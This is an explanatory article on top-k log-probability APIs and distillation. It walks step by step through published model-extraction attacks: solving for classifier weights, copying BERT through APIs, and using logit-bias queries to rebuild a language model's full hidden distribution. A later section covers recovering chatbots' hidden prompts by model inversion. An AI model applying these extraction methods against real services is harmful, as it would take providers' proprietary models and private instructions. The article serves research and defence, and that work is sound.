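# Top-k log-probability APIs and how close they come to distillation from a model's weights

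## How a language model produces token probabilities and what an API returns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most companies that own one sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a prompt, and the company's servers run the model and return text. The model's parameters, called weights, stay on the servers. Some APIs also list a few likely alternatives to each word or word fragment, with the logarithm of each alternative's probability. Some of these also let the customer raise or lower the probability of particular alternatives.

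Customers use log-probabilities for tasks such as checking how much probability a classifier assigns to its answer. Log-probabilities also help with distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first. They give a customer more information to train on than text alone, but less than the weights would, because someone with the weights can distil from everything the model computes.

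### From prompt to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the set of tokens it can produce, and V is the size of that set. Meta's 2023 LLaMA models had a V of 32,000. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) uses seven newer open models with vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens.

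The software first splits the prompt into tokens and converts each token to a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates every vector using information from the vectors before it. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position after the final layer. This vector is called the hidden state, g, and its length is the hidden dimension, d, which is between 2,048 and 8,192 in the seven models.

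The output projection layer then turns the hidden state, g, into scores. This layer is a matrix, W, with d columns and V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. The product z = W·g gives each token a raw score, called a logit. (Papers also call W the unembedding or the embedding projection, and some models add a fixed offset to each logit.) Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so W holds about 620 million of its eight billion or so parameters. All of the logits at a position are computed from the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, a constraint that researchers exploited in 2024.

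Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary.

probability of token v = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u

The result is the full distribution, which gives the probability of each of the V tokens at one position. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) expresses the model in this form, as softmax(W·g), where g stands for all the computation before the last layer. To produce text, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation for the next position.

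### A model with five tokens

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prompt is "The cat slept on the", the vocabulary has five tokens, and the hidden dimension is two. The network has computed the hidden state g = (1, 2).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability with +6 on "moon" | Logprob with +6 on "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 64.1% | −0.44 | 23.4% | −1.45 |
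| sofa | (0, 1) | 2 | 23.6% | −1.44 | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| floor | (1, 0) | 1 | 8.7% | −2.44 | 3.2% | −3.45 |
| roof | (2, −1) | 0 | 3.2% | −3.44 | 1.2% | −4.45 |
| moon | (0, −1) | −2 | 0.4% | −5.44 | 63.6% | −0.45 |

The logit of "mat" is 1×1 + 1×2 = 3, and e³ is about 20.09. The five exponentials add up to 31.33, so the probability of "mat" is 20.09 / 31.33, or 64.1%. The log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of that probability, here −0.44. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of zero, and less likely tokens have more negative ones. Each logprob in the table is the logit minus 3.44, the natural logarithm of 31.33.

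The top-k tokens are the k most probable tokens at a position. An API that returns the top 2 would give log-probabilities of −0.44 for "mat" and −1.44 for "sofa". From these the customer can work out that the remaining tokens have a combined probability of 12.3%, called the tail mass, but not how much of it belongs to each of "floor", "roof" and "moon".

A logit bias is a number that the customer can add to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. The last two columns show a bias of +6 on "moon", which raises its logit from −2 to 4. The exponentials now add up to 85.79, so every probability changes, but the other four tokens keep the same proportions to one another. The top 2 log-probabilities are now −0.45 for "moon" and −1.45 for "mat". The customer can subtract the bias of 6 from this gap of 1 to find that, without the bias, "moon" is 5 below "mat", at −5.44. One extra query has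 therefore revealed the log-probability of a token that the first answer left out. From 2023, researchers developed this into a systematic method.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If all five logits rise by 10, each exponential grows by a factor of about 22,000, and so does their sum, so the factor cancels. The probabilities therefore determine the logits only up to one unknown constant per position. Not knowing this constant doesn't hurt distillation, because it would cancel in the imitating model too.

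### What real APIs send back

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) asks GPT-4o mini, a small model, to sort news headlines into four categories and return its two most likely tokens. For a headline about a tennis champion who plays in a symphony orchestra, "Art" has a logprob of −0.028 (97.23%) and "Sports" has −4.278 (1.39%), which leaves a tail mass of about 1.4%. For a headline about a new smartphone, "Technology" has a logprob of 0.0 and the runner-up has −18.75, a probability below one in a hundred million. The logprobs give the customer some information beyond the text of the first answer, but almost none beyond the text of the second.

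According to OpenAI's reference page for the same interface, *Create chat completion*, the API now returns up to 20 tokens per position, though it may return fewer than the customer requests. The API also accepts a logit bias between −100 and 100 for each token. Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI also return between 1 and 20 alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). The top 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000 often hold nearly all of the probability.

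Many current models return no log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use the logprob settings only with reasoning turned off, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model.

### Distillation from probabilities and from text

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the practice in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. Hinton and his coauthors wanted to compress their own large networks into small ones that need less compute to run, so they already had access to the teacher.

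"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" argues for using probabilities because even those given to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier that recognises a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratio between the two reflects how the network groups things, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't show.

For a language model, write q for the teacher's distribution at a position and p for the student's. The usual loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the forward KL divergence:

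KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v)), summed over all V tokens

The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and is zero only when the two are identical. For the five-token teacher above, a student that gives every token 20% has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. Many papers write the loss as a cross-entropy, −Σ q(v) · log p(v), which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so training is the same with either.

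The gradient of this loss with respect to the student's logit for token v is p(v) − q(v), and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. For the evenly spread student, the gradient is −0.44 on "mat", −0.04 on "sofa", +0.11 on "floor", +0.17 on "roof" and +0.20 on "moon". One step raises "mat" strongly, barely changes "sofa" and lowers the other three, with larger drops for tokens the teacher gives less probability. If the student instead gets only the teacher's text, and the teacher happened to write "mat", the gradient is −0.80 on "mat" and +0.20 on each of the others. Training then lowers "sofa" as much as "moon", even though "sofa" is a good continuation.

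If the teacher samples the next token repeatedly from the same prompt, the average of the text-only gradients approaches the gradient from the probabilities, but averaging out the noise takes many draws. In the toy case, a distiller would need about 230 draws to expect a single "moon", and about 2,300 to estimate the probability of "mat" with a standard error of one percentage point. One query with logprobs returns the probability of "mat" directly. In practice, a distiller seldom repeats a prompt that often and relies on similar passages elsewhere in the training text to average out the noise.

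Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training set. It still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, after the researchers raised one output offset that training had left too low. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

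### Whether the small probabilities matter

If so much of the information is in the small probabilities, an API that returns only the largest ones could omit the most useful part. Hinton and colleagues noted that even with the full distribution, a probability of one in a million hardly affects the loss, however informative it is. They therefore divided every logit by a temperature, T, before the softmax. At T = 2, the toy teacher's probability for "mat" falls from 64.1% to 43.9%, and "moon" rises from 0.4% to 3.6%, which is large enough to affect the loss. Someone with logprobs for all V tokens can apply a temperature as easily as someone with the logits, because the constant that separates the two cancels in the softmax, but a customer with only the top 2 can apply it only between those two tokens.

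They were less sure that the student should learn from the smallest values. The teacher's training hardly constrains its most negative logits, so these may be mostly noise. When they shrank the student to 30 units per layer, moderate temperatures worked better than high ones, which suggests that a small student benefits from ignoring the most negative logits. They left the balance between signal and noise as an empirical question, which studies of truncated probabilities in 2025 and 2026 examined directly for language models.

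### Token-level and sequence-level distillation

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted distillation to translation systems, which make a chain of predictions for each sentence rather than the single prediction needed to classify a digit. They used two forms. Token-level distillation, which they call word-level, adds up the loss given above over every position in a text. Sequence-level distillation compares the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to whole sentences. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so Kim and Rush replaced the sum over all of them with a single term, the translation the teacher found by beam search. This procedure extends several partial translations at once and returns the best-scoring one it finds. They had the teacher translate the training set this way, then trained the student on those translations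 as if people had written them.

The survey *KD4MT* (2026) lists "soft" and "hard" distillation as other names for token-level and sequence-level distillation. Token-level distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, while sequence-level distillation, as Kim and Rush formulated it, needs only text and so works through any API.

The advantage of using the probabilities is less clear in their results than in theory. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation; higher is better.

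| Student | No distillation | Token-level | Sequence-level | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 84 million parameters | 17.6 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| English–German, 49 million parameters | 16.9 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Thai–English, 8 million parameters | 12.7 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 14.2 |

On English–German, the teacher's text helped students more than its probabilities did. But the two methods also used different sentences, because the token-level students trained on human translations and the sequence-level students on the teacher's. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, since both students train on the teacher's sentences and only one also gets its probabilities. The probabilities added 0.7 and 0.8 points for the two smaller students and nothing for the largest. Kim and Rush also tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. A temperature of 1 worked best, so giving more weight to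 less likely words did not help.

The sequence-level students translated well but did not closely match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher gave its own word-by-word output an average of 1.3% of the probability over all possible sentences, while the 84-million-parameter student gave its output 16.9%. The student had learned the teacher's most probable translation but lost most of the spread around it. Carlini and colleagues describe a distinction from research on model theft between accuracy and fidelity. A copy has accuracy if it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, and fidelity if it gives the same outputs on every input. Training on the teacher's text can bring a student close to the teacher's accuracy, but access to the teacher's probabilities should help most with fidelity.

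Token-level distillation also needs a text on which to compare the two models position by position. Off-policy distillation uses a text fixed in advance, while in on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. The on-policy method is awkward over an API such as OpenAI's, which reports logprobs for the tokens its own model has just produced.

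### Four levels of access

| Access | What the distiller sees at one position | In the five-token example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | One token, drawn from the distribution | "mat" |
| Top-k logprobs, with or without logit bias | k tokens with their logprobs, and the tail mass by subtraction; with logit bias, a new list for every bias tried | "mat" −0.44 and "sofa" −1.44; with +6 on "moon", "moon" −0.45 and "mat" −1.45 |
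| Full distribution | The probabilities of all V tokens, and so the logits up to one constant | All five probabilities |
| Held weights | The exact logits, the hidden state g, the matrix W and the workings of every earlier layer | g = (1, 2), all of W, and the logits 3, 2, 1, 0 and −2 |

Gray-box access means that an API shows some probabilities or accepts a logit bias but does not expose the weights. This includes APIs that accept a bias but return only text, an intermediate case that Carlini and colleagues also studied. They knew of no commercial model whose API returned all the logits, so customers who want the full distribution have generally had to reconstruct it.

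Held weights are weights the distiller possesses, whether by right, by open release or by theft. Besides providing extra numbers, they let the holder run the teacher on any text, including the student's, without a fee or a limit on queries. The holder can also save storage by keeping hidden states instead of logits, since anyone who has W can rebuild the logits from them. By Khanbayov and Kurban's figures, the logits of Qwen3-8B at one position take up 303,872 bytes and the hidden state takes up 8,192.

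Full-logit distillation by someone who holds the weights is therefore the standard for judging gray-box access. How close a customer can come to it depends on how much of the full distribution and the underlying model carefully designed queries can recover from a few logprobs. It also depends on how much worse a student model performs when trained without the rest.

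## 2016 to 2022: early evidence that returned probabilities help copy a model

The first models that researchers copied through APIs were far smaller than today's language models. In 2016, companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML trained models on customers' data and charged for queries to them. All four returned the predicted class with a confidence score, which is a class probability. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that these scores often let a customer work out the model's parameters exactly.

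### Solving for a small model's parameters

The simplest target was logistic regression, which chooses between two classes. The model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total, z, into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). An attacker who sees p can recover z, because z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each returned probability therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant, so the attacker needs only one more query than the model has features.

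Suppose a spam filter uses two features, whether a message contains a link and whether the recipient knows the sender. The attacker sends three messages.

| Message | Returned probability of spam | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link, unknown sender | 26.89% | −1 | constant = −1 |
| Link, unknown sender | 73.11% | 1 | link weight = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| No link, known sender | 4.74% | −3 | sender weight = −3 − (−1) = −2 |

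The attacker now has the whole model and can predict, without querying the service, that a message with a link from a known sender will score −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, which is a 26.89% probability of spam. If the service had returned only labels, the attacker would have seen "not spam", "spam" and "not spam", which reveal only the signs of the three sums. A model with a link weight of 4 would give the same three labels but label the fourth message spam.

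The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logprob of one class minus the logprob of the other. As in the logit-bias example with "moon", the subtraction cancels the unknown constant and leaves the difference between the two logits.

Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions that they had trained on public datasets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The copies agreed with the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The researchers also attacked a live service, using 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a digit classifier that they had trained in their own Amazon account.

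The equations for neural networks and for models with more than two classes have no direct solution, so the researchers used gradient descent to search for parameters that reproduced the returned probabilities. This is distillation, except that the student has the same architecture as the teacher and the teacher is tiny. One of their networks had 2,225 parameters, so several thousand answers were enough to determine its behaviour almost completely.

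They then tested the defence of returning only labels. Without scores, an attacker can still look for inputs where the label flips, which lie on the boundary between two classes. The attacker can also query inputs for which the current copy's predictions are least certain, then retrain the copy on the answers.

| Target | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | Full agreement, 41 queries | Over 99% agreement, 827 queries |
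| Multiclass regression | Full agreement, 260 queries | Over 99.9% agreement, 26,000 queries |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | Over 99.9% agreement, 5,410 queries | 99.2% agreement, 108,200 queries |

The query counts are averages over several datasets. For two-class models, an older boundary-searching method by Lowd and Meek gave more precise copies than retraining, but it took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as solving the equations. Withholding scores therefore meant that copying took more queries, but did not prevent it. For the neural networks, the researchers doubted that the attack would still save money compared with paying for predictions.

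On multiclass regressions, the attack worked as well with probabilities rounded to four or five decimal places as with exact ones. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than with labels alone.

### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) measures a copy's accuracy against the correct answers and its fidelity against the original model's answers, mistakes included, on a chosen set of inputs. A copy that corrects the original's mistakes therefore gains accuracy but loses fidelity. Accuracy is enough for someone who only wants an equally good spam filter, but reproducing a particular filter requires fidelity. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, which requires the copy and the original to agree on every possible input. Their weights can still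 differ, because different weights can compute the same function.

A thief who wants a working product needs accuracy. Fidelity matters more to someone studying the original, for example to find inputs that fool it, because an input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the original too.

Jagielski and colleagues also ran an early test of truncated probabilities. The teacher was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images, and the students learned from its answers on ImageNet, a public dataset with 1,000 classes. The larger student, trained on all 1.3 million ImageNet images, had the correct class among its top five guesses 94.26% of the time when it learned from all 1,000 probabilities, 94.21% when it learned from only the five largest, and 93.70% when it learned from ImageNet's own labels without a teacher. The larger student's top-five fidelity to the teacher fell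 slightly with truncation, from 96.24% to 95.85%, but a smaller student's rose from 94.64% to 94.87%.

This evidence suggests that the other 995 probabilities barely helped the students. But the test covered only each student's five highest guesses, so it could not show whether the students had matched the teacher's small probabilities.

More information from the API may not be enough for perfect fidelity, because training is partly random. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the researchers trained copies with the same random initial weights and the same order of examples as the original. Graphics processors still introduced small arithmetic differences, and the best copies agreed with the original on 93.7% of test images. Copies with different initial weights and ordering agreed with it on 93.4% of test images, but on only 60.2% of random-noise images.

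They also proved that, for some networks, any copying method that relies only on queries needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. For example, a two-layer network can output zero everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space. Even a customer who sees every logit has to query a point in that region to learn that it exists. Someone who holds the weights doesn't have to search for the region through an API, though checking whether two networks are equivalent can still be very hard.

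### Copying BERT with and without probabilities

By 2019, most text classifiers started from a public model such as Google's BERT, which turns a passage into vectors. A company would add a small output layer and train the whole model further, or fine-tune it, on its own labelled data. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019), the attacker has none of the company's data, but sends made-up queries to its API and fine-tunes a fresh copy of BERT on the answers.

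Some queries were strings of random words, and others were sentences from Wikipedia. For MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. They usually sent as many queries as the victim model had training examples. Random words produced a copy of a sentiment classifier with 90.1% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the original, and Wikipedia text raised the copy's accuracy to 91.4%. That attack cost $62, and the most expensive one in the study cost about $500.

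The researchers then repeated the Wikipedia runs on three tasks, giving the attacker only the winning label.

| Task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy: probabilities / labels | Agreement with victim: probabilities / labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment, two classes) | 93.1% | 91.4% / 91.3% | 94.9% / 94.2% |
| MNLI (inference, three classes) | 85.8% | 77.8% / 77.1% | 82.2% / 80.9% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 76.1% | 66.8% / 66.0% | 72.5% / 73.0% |

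The probabilities raised accuracy by less than one point on every task. They raised agreement by up to 1.3 points on two tasks and did not raise it on BoolQ. Krishna and colleagues concluded that hiding the full distribution is "not a viable defense strategy".

This is compatible with the 2016 result because the two attacks use the probabilities differently. Solving equations requires precise values, whereas a student model that starts from BERT has already learned English and mostly needs to learn which task to perform, for which tens of thousands of labels work well. The experiment's design also meant that probabilities could help little. With two classes, the full distribution is a single number, and the comparison used large query budgets, which reduce the disadvantage of learning from noisier labels. On MNLI, making ten times as many queries with probabilities raised the copy's accuracy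 only from 77.8% to 79.3%, so something other than the number of answers was limiting it.

Although the copies were accurate on the original task, they also agreed with their victims much less outside it. A copied question-answering model scored 86.6 for overlap with its victim's answers on ordinary test questions, but only 59.2 on Wikipedia-based questions like those the copy had trained on.

### Recovering a private final layer

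*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) applied the equation-solving method to language models. "Grey-box" here means that the attacker has both the probabilities from the API and the public model, called the encoder, from which the target was built. The target feeds the encoder's output vector, g, into a private final layer that gives class i the score a(i)·g + b(i), and the API returns the logprob of every class.

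If the company has left the encoder unchanged, the attacker can compute g for any sentence at home. Subtracting the first class's logprob from another's gives

logprob(i) − logprob(1) = (a(i) − a(1))·g + (b(i) − b(1))

The calculation is the same as for the spam filter, with the numbers in g as the features. BERT-base, the smaller of Google's two original BERT models, produces a g of 768 numbers, so 769 sentences are enough in principle. On the sentiment task, 769 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on every test sentence, and about twice as many achieved the same agreement on MNLI. The attacker can use ordinary sentences, so a provider would struggle to tell the attack from normal use.

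However, few companies would leave the encoder unchanged, because targets built that way scored only 75% on sentiment and 43% on MNLI, where guessing scores 33%. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder as well, those scores rose to 91% and 83%, but the attacker's encoder no longer matched the target's. Agreement fell to 83% on sentiment and 44% on MNLI. The sentiment result was about ten points below that of Krishna and colleagues' method, but it took only 1,821 queries instead of 67,349.

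A combined attack first trained a copy on the returned probabilities, using the method of Krishna and colleagues, and then used the same answers to solve for a better final layer. With the larger of two query budgets, the resulting copy was at least as accurate as one made by training alone in 17 of 18 comparisons, and up to three points more accurate.

The final layer of this classifier has the same form as a language model's output projection layer, W. Solving for the classifier's layer required knowing g, which a customer of a fully private model does not know. Researchers removed that requirement only in 2024.

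### Why exact copying stopped at small networks

The most precise attacks of this period recovered every layer, but only of networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the output of the whole network follows straight segments joined at sharp bends. Jagielski and colleagues exploited the bends in four steps:

1. Move the input along a straight line until the slope of the output changes. A single ReLU unit has switched on or off at that point.
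2. Nudge each input feature on either side of the bend and compare the slopes. The differences give the unit's incoming weights relative to one another, though not yet their signs.
3. Work out the signs with further queries, and repeat for every unit in the first layer.
4. Solve linear equations for the second and last layer.

For networks with 100,000 parameters, this took about 1.2 million queries and produced copies that agreed with the originals on 99.98% of test digits. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended the idea to deeper networks by recovering one layer at a time and accounting for its effect before moving to the next. They copied a network of about 100,000 parameters with a maximum output error of about 0.00000003, but their deeper examples had only a few thousand parameters. They assumed that the attacker knew the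 architecture, could send any numbers as input and received the raw output in 64-bit precision.

A commercial language model breaks almost all of these assumptions, as Carlini and colleagues explained in their 2024 paper. Its inputs are discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change one by a millionth to measure a slope. It uses activation functions other than ReLU, so the sharp bends are missing, and it contains components such as attention that the attacks can't handle. Its API returns numbers of limited precision, which is a problem because errors in each recovered layer carry over to the next. Size is another obstacle, since even Qwen3-8B, small by current standards, has roughly 80,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2020 study. But a customer can still read probabilities at the output, where the last step is still a matrix multiplication.

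### What the GPT-3 API returned

OpenAI opened an API to GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model, in 2020. Customers sent text to a "completions" endpoint, and the model continued it. OpenAI's current reference page for that endpoint lists a setting that returns the logprobs of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, plus that of the token the model chose, or six at most. The limits in 2020 may have been different. The chosen token can fall outside the top five, so a customer who samples repeatedly will sometimes see the logprob of an unlikely token. The endpoint also accepts a logit bias, and the page's example uses a bias of −100 to stop the model from producing its end-of-text token.

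Developers had ordinary reasons to want logprobs. GPT-3 writes free text, but many applications need a choice from a fixed list, such as "refund", "complaint" or "other". cappr, a Python library, makes the choice by using an OpenAI model's logprobs to calculate how probable each candidate answer is after the prompt. The logprobs of successive tokens add up to the logprob of the whole phrase, so a developer can compare answers of several tokens without interpreting generated text. The library also accepts prior probabilities, for developers who know that one category is more common than another.

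To do this, the API must score text that the developer supplies. On-policy distillation also requires such scoring, though a distiller would get only a few logprobs at each position.

### What researchers believed by 2022

In published results, how much returned probabilities helped depended on the kind of attack. They greatly reduced the number of queries needed to solve for a small model's parameters and made it possible to solve for a known encoder's final layer. For a student that started from a good public model, they seemed to add about one point or nothing, and hiding them looked like a weak defence.

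That second finding came from tasks with two or three classes. GPT-3 chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every position, so a single sampled token leaves out far more of the distribution. Kim and Rush had compared text with probabilities for translation models, but they had access to the teacher's weights. *Survey* (2021), a review of how deployed models leak information, states that copying generative models through queries "remains unexplored". Its one suggestion is to train on the model's outputs for random inputs, which would not use probabilities.

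## 2023 to early 2024: recovering the full distribution from a few log-probabilities

Around the end of 2023, OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens at a position, and customers could add a bias of between −100 and 100 to as many as 300 tokens per query. The earlier "moon" example used one such bias to reveal one hidden logprob. Between November 2023 and early 2024, three research groups published ways to do this for the whole vocabulary and so recover the full distribution. The interfaces they studied have since changed. For example, after Carlini and colleagues reported their methods to OpenAI, the company stopped the bias from affecting the logprobs its API returned.

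### Searching with text alone

The first method, from *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), works even if the API returns no logprobs. It needs only a logit bias and a temperature of zero, which makes the API return the most likely token every time. If a customer gradually raises the bias on another token, that token eventually replaces the top token. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between the two tokens' unbiased logits.

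The customer can find that point by binary search. In the five-token example, where "mat" is the most likely token, suppose the customer wants the gap for "moon". The customer doubles the bias until "moon" overtakes "mat", then repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range.

| Bias on "moon" | Token returned | Possible range of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | mat | more than 3 |
| 6 | moon | 3 to 6 |
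| 4.5 | mat | 4.5 to 6 |
| 5.25 | moon | 4.5 to 5.25 |
| 4.875 | mat | 4.875 to 5.25 |
| 5.0625 | moon | 4.875 to 5.0625 |

The true gap is 5, and each further query would halve the range around it. The same search would find gaps of 1, 2 and 3 for "sofa", "floor" and "roof". These gaps determine the distribution because each token's probability is e^(−gap) times that of "mat". The five factors, counting 1 for "mat", add up to 1.56, so "mat" has a probability of 1/1.56, or 64.1%. Multiplying this by each of the other factors gives the remaining probabilities.

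The search takes about one query per bit of precision for each token in the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 20 bits for each would take 640,000 queries for a single position. Morris and colleagues tested the method on a copy of Llama 2 that they ran themselves behind a simulated API. The method produced useful distributions in fewer queries than repeated sampling did.

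They wanted the distribution to recover hidden prompts, such as a company's private instructions to its chatbot, rather than for distillation. They trained a second network to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities of the next token. With full distributions from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, this network recovered 27% of the test prompts word for word. In a smaller experiment, they kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens, which held 98% of the probability on average, and the BLEU score of the reconstructed prompts fell from 38.5 to 21.4. The tail therefore contains a good deal of information about the prompt, but it may contain little that a student model needs, since the student only has to predict the next token.

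### Comparing each token with the most likely one

With logprobs, a customer can skip the search and calculate the gap from a single biased query. Suppose the customer adds a bias B to token i, and the API returns two logprobs from the biased distribution: y(i) for the biased token and y(R) for R, the token that was most likely without any bias. Each logprob is a logit minus the logarithm of the same sum of exponentials, S:

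y(i) = z(i) + B − ln S

y(R) = z(R) − ln S

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the unknown S:

z(R) − z(i) = y(R) − y(i) + B

Carlini and colleagues call R the reference token. They print the last term as −B, but their own definition of the biased logprob leads to +B. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) worked out the same method independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and use +B. In the earlier example with "moon", the formula gives the correct gap, −1.45 + 0.45 + 6 = 5. With −B, it would give −7, which would make "moon" more likely than "mat".

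The customer can fill the other places on the list with more biased tokens. If the API returned the top 3, a bias of 6 on both "roof" and "moon" would give the following result.

| Token | Bias | Logprob returned | Gap below "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| roof | 6 | −0.19 | −3.19 + 0.19 + 6 = 3 |
| moon | 6 | −2.19 | −3.19 + 2.19 + 6 = 5 |
| mat | 0 | −3.19 | 0 |

The customer knows from an unbiased query that "mat" has a logprob of −0.44, so "roof" is at −3.44 and "moon" at −5.44. If an API returns five logprobs, each query reveals those of four new tokens. The fifth belongs to the reference token, which stays on the list because no unbiased token ranks above it. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, recovering the whole distribution takes 25,000 queries.

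### Why five tokens per query worked worse than four

The reference token takes up a place that could show a fifth new token. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* gives a formula that doesn't need a reference token. In the simplest case, the customer biases one token and sees only that token's new probability. A bias of b multiplies the token's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^b, because it multiplies that token's exponentiated logit by e^b and leaves the others unchanged. With a bias of 6, "moon" has a probability of 63.6%, or odds of 1.75. Dividing by e⁶, about 403, gives the original odds of 0.0043, or a probability of 0.43%.

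The same reasoning extends to five biased tokens at once, which would reduce the total to 20,000 queries. But the formula depends on the probability left over for the unbiased tokens, and a large bias makes that almost vanish. With a bias of 100, the probability of "moon" differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The API would return a logprob of zero, and nobody could recover the original odds from that. The reference-token method still works with the same bias, because "mat" would appear with a logprob of −95 and the calculation would be −95 − 0 + 100 = 5.

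A smaller bias avoids the rounding problem but may fail to bring an unlikely token onto the list. Justin Chiu's software library openlogprobs starts with a small bias on the whole vocabulary and raises it for tokens that haven't yet appeared. When Carlini and colleagues tested their own version of the five-token method, they had to repeat many queries with adjusted biases. Their version used more than twice as many queries as the reference-token method and gave less precise results.

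A more awkward problem was that OpenAI's API didn't always give the same answer to the same query. Finlayson and colleagues treated it as a set of slightly different copies of the model, one of which answered each query at random. They suggested that hardware differences might explain this. Combining answers from different copies would give a distribution that matched none of them, so they biased only three tokens in each query and left room on the list for the two most likely unbiased ones. The difference between those two tokens' log-probabilities stays the same whatever the customer does to the other tokens, but it varies slightly from copy to copy, so it identifies the copy that answered. The customer can then sort the answers by copy and keep querying until one set is complete.

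### If the API returns only one logprob

Carlini and colleagues also asked how far a provider could restrict the API before recovery failed. They considered an API that returned only the most likely token's logprob and allowed only two bias values, 0 and −1. A customer could not use these biases to push an unlikely token to the top. But applying the −1 bias to one token slightly raises the probability of every other token, including the top one, by an amount that depends on how probable the biased token was.

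Write p for the unknown probability of token t, and N for the sum of all the exponentials without any bias.

1. The customer sends an unbiased query and sees the top token's logprob, y = z(top) − ln N.
2. The customer repeats the query with a bias of −1 on t. This divides t's exponential by e, so the sum falls from N to N·(1 − p + p/e). The top token's logprob is now y′ = z(top) − ln N − ln(1 − p + p/e).
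3. Subtracting gives y − y′ = ln(1 − (1 − 1/e)·p).
4. Solving for p gives p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e).

The result is the token's probability, and the customer takes its logarithm to get the logprob. (The paper's main text calls the result a logprob, but the derivation in its appendix is for the probability.) The first query is shared by all tokens, and each token then needs one more query.

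When the customer lowers the logit of "moon" by 1, the top token's logprob rises from −0.4445 to −0.4418. The old logprob minus the new one is −0.0027, and 1 − exp(−0.0027) is about 0.0027. Dividing that by 0.632, which is 1 − exp(−1), gives 0.0043, the correct probability of "moon".

This calculation needs several decimal places. An API that rounded logprobs to two would return −0.44 both times, and "moon" would seem to have a probability of zero. Real vocabularies contain far less likely tokens. Lowering one with a probability of one in a billion would change the top logprob by less than a billionth, which is too small a difference to represent in an ordinary 32-bit number near −0.44. The method therefore gives decent values for the more likely tokens but not for the least likely ones.

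### Searching for many tokens at once

A provider could also withhold logprobs altogether. A customer could then still use something like the binary search of Morris and colleagues, but it is inefficient because each query gives only a yes or no. Carlini and colleagues obtained up to about eight bits per query by biasing up to 300 tokens at once, so that the model might output any of them.

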